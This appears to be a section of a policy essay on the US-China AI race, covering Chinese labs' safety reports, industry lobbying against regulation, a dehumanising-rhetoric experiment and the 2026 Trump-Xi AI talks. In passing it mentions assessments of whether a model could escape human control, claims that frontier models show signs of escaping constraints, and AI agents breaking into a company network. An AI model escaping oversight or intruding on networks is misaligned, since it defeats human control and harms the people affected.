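*The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that other Chinese companies have also become more careful. Tencent published an 81-page safety document, including outside evaluations, for its Hy4 model. DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its latest model. This was a change from past practice. An analysis Thorbecke cites found that developers had published safety reports with only 3.6 percent of 857 model releases since 2021.

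These steps don't fit either side's argument. Critics would expect a China under pressure to cut corners, and supporters would expect caution to come from the leader. The most likely explanation is that the models had become more dangerous, which gives a developer reason to be careful whether it is ahead or behind.

### What companies do with the argument

Abiri mainly examines what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Part of his evidence is what companies told the White House in March 2025, when it was preparing its AI Action Plan.

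OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that state laws could undermine national security. It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Abiri also quotes Anthropic's request that the government remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment".

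Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and that OpenAI cited China as a reason for every proposal, including looser copyright rules. The article also describes a 2024 campaign against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. A website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". American models were ahead at the time, so the US lead evidently didn't stop the bill's opponents from appealing to the fear of losing it.

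This is good evidence that companies use the argument against regulation, but weaker evidence that the argument works. Companies that dislike rules would have opposed these anyway. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 but signed a lighter law, SB 53, a year later. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters said America needed the ban to beat China, but it never became law.

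The argument also need not lead to deregulation. In the same submission, Anthropic asked for "robust capabilities to rapidly assess any powerful AI system", and Amodei now wants binding safety laws as well as a lead over China. Abiri sums up the position he opposes as "win first, tidy up later", which fairly describes OpenAI's submission but not Amodei's recent essays. However, lawmakers can accept Amodei's reasons for fearing China and ignore his reasons for regulating American companies.

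Abiri sees a similar pattern in Beijing, where regulators dropped a plan to license generative AI services in advance. He admits that the evidence about their motives is circumstantial.

### Is China racing?

If China isn't trying to win the AI race, the claim that it would race whatever America did is false, and supporters of the democratic-lead argument lose the assumption that helps them most. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at the University of Cambridge, and Stephen Cave warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could encourage developers to neglect safety and could make conflict more likely.

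He has since gone further. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, he writes that the story of a US-China race for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He says that almost all its promoters are in the West, that many of them profit from it, and that the actual race is mainly among American companies.

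The Transformer article, based on a paper he co-wrote, gives the evidence about China:

- The government's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for using AI, does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It concentrates on putting AI to use in industry.
- The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI.
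- The government has not pooled the country's computing power, as a state programme to build AGI would require.
- Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

The historian Niall Ferguson disagrees. His paper for the Hoover Institution (Ferguson 2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as racing. Chinese companies compete to build better models, and several of their chief executives say they want AGI. This competition can shorten America's lead even without a crash programme by the Chinese government. But a government that will take any risk to win is a different problem, and in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought China did not appear "bent on racing to superintelligence".

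Ó hÉigeartaigh's deeper worry is that the fiction will come true because Americans act on it. There is little evidence for this. After the White House published its Action Plan in July 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said its opening line, about a race for global dominance, had made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. But TC260 has strengthened the passages on catastrophic risk in both revisions of its safety framework since then, which suggests that those people had not lost.

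The evidence that China reacts to restrictions is somewhat better. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that further American controls would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If so, chip controls could lengthen the lead for a few years and then leave the United States with less influence over Chinese AI than before.

### An experiment on hostile language

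Experiments can directly test the claim that hostile language blocks cooperation. In September 2026 a Singapore newspaper printed Lorenzo Falcucci's letter *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, which responded to Amodei's essay. Falcucci cited a study that found the public less willing to cooperate with adversaries after hearing negative descriptions of them. He did not name the study, but his account fits an experiment by Ghosn and Bayram (2025) in *The cost of dehumanization*.

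They recruited 1,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov in late 2018. Everyone read that the terrorist group ISIS was a serious threat and that American military and intelligence chiefs thought they needed Iran's help to defeat it in Syria. Participants then read about a fictional senator who had opposed working with Iran but changed his mind after a briefing.

The experiment varied the senator's earlier statement about Iran and his party. In half the versions, he had said that a "messianic apocalyptic cult" ran Iran and that a deal with it was like a deal with the devil. In the other half, he had said only that America should not cooperate with Iran under any circumstances. He was a Republican in half the versions of each statement and a Democrat in the rest. Participants then rated their own support for cooperation from 1 to 4, and the analysis used 908 answers.

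| Senator's party and earlier language | Strongly support cooperation | Strongly oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Republican, plain opposition | 20% | 7% |
| Republican, dehumanising language | 9% | 16% |
| Democrat, dehumanising language | 13% | 11% |

In estimates from a statistical model, average support was 2.85 after the Republican senator's plain opposition and 2.45 after his dehumanising language. The estimated share who supported cooperation with Iran at all fell from about 73 percent to about 52 percent. That is a large effect for one remark, although a slim majority still favoured cooperation. The effect was smaller when the senator was a Democrat.

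The result applies less directly to Amodei than Falcucci suggests. The senator in the comparison group was also hostile to Iran, so the experiment measured what dehumanising language adds to ordinary hostility. Amodei calls China's government authoritarian and a grave danger, but he doesn't call it a cult or a devil, and he describes the Chinese people as its most likely victims. The experiment was also about Iran and terrorism, and its participants were ordinary Americans rather than people who negotiate treaties. Falcucci acknowledges this last limit.

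Two other studies make the general idea more plausible. *How promise-breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes toward bilateral US–China trade cooperation* reports experiments with 4,181 people in the two countries. In both countries, people reacted more strongly to statements about a trading partner's bad behaviour than to those about its good behaviour. In *Angry Rhetoric*, Brutger, Clark and Zvobgo found that an aggressive tone lowered support for the World Trade Organization, whatever the content of the message. Neither study is about AI, but someone could easily repeat Ghosn and Bayram's experiment with Amodei's sentences and a proposed AI agreement with China.

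### The talks of 2026

Presidents can ignore public opinion for a while, and Trump and Xi discussed AI three times in 2026. When Trump visited Beijing in May, they agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) called it the first such dialogue under Trump's administration.

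The weeks before Xi's return visit were full of hostile language, including the accusations of distillation and Amodei's essay, but the summit went ahead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that on 26 September the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. The summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

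The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Thorbecke quotes a narrower version, in which AI must not be autonomous "for major military actions". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without describing any. China's official account included one line on AI, which mentioned preventing security risks and keeping the technology under human control, but not military decisions.

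That same month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It said an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. American hostility had evidently not persuaded the Party that loss of control was only an American scare story, although Thorbecke says Chinese officials still dismiss such threats in public as fearmongering. The essay is weaker evidence about which agreements the Party would sign than about its fears.

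One can read this record as evidence that cooperation can survive hostile language. The best example is Bessent, who wrote in the spring that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard" and announced an agreement with China in November. But hostility may also have limited that cooperation, since three meetings produced one channel, some undefined guardrails and a military promise that the two sides describe differently and that Thorbecke called "the lowest imaginable bar".

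We can't tell from the record which reading is right, because there is no friendlier period to compare it with. Biden's advisers also thought constantly about beating China, according to the Transformer article, and his best-known agreement with China on AI was similarly modest. In November 2024, he and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Hostile words also come with hostile acts. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the détente after Shenzhen. If Beijing offers little, the chip curbs may be the reason, in which case politer speeches would not change that.

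Other causes could also explain thin agreements. Neither country has a good way to verify what the other is building. Trump also dislikes international rules in general. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported a refusal that would have disappointed America's allies as much as China. Cooperation may have survived only because the summer's accidents frightened both governments, in which case it could fade as the fear does.

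Planned cooperation may even be the cause of hostile language, rather than the effect. A president about to make a deal with a rival has a reason to sound tough first, to protect himself from critics at home. Hostile language would then come just before cooperation without helping or harming it.

The record also doesn't support Anthropic's prediction that China will bargain more readily when it is far behind. China agreed to talks when its models were only months behind. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing. That account flatters Beijing, but a narrow lead could plausibly make the leading country more willing to talk.

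The incident channel may eventually provide better evidence than the summits have. If AI agents like those in the OpenAI incident broke into a Chinese company's network, American officials would have to decide quickly whether to warn a government that many of them call an enemy.
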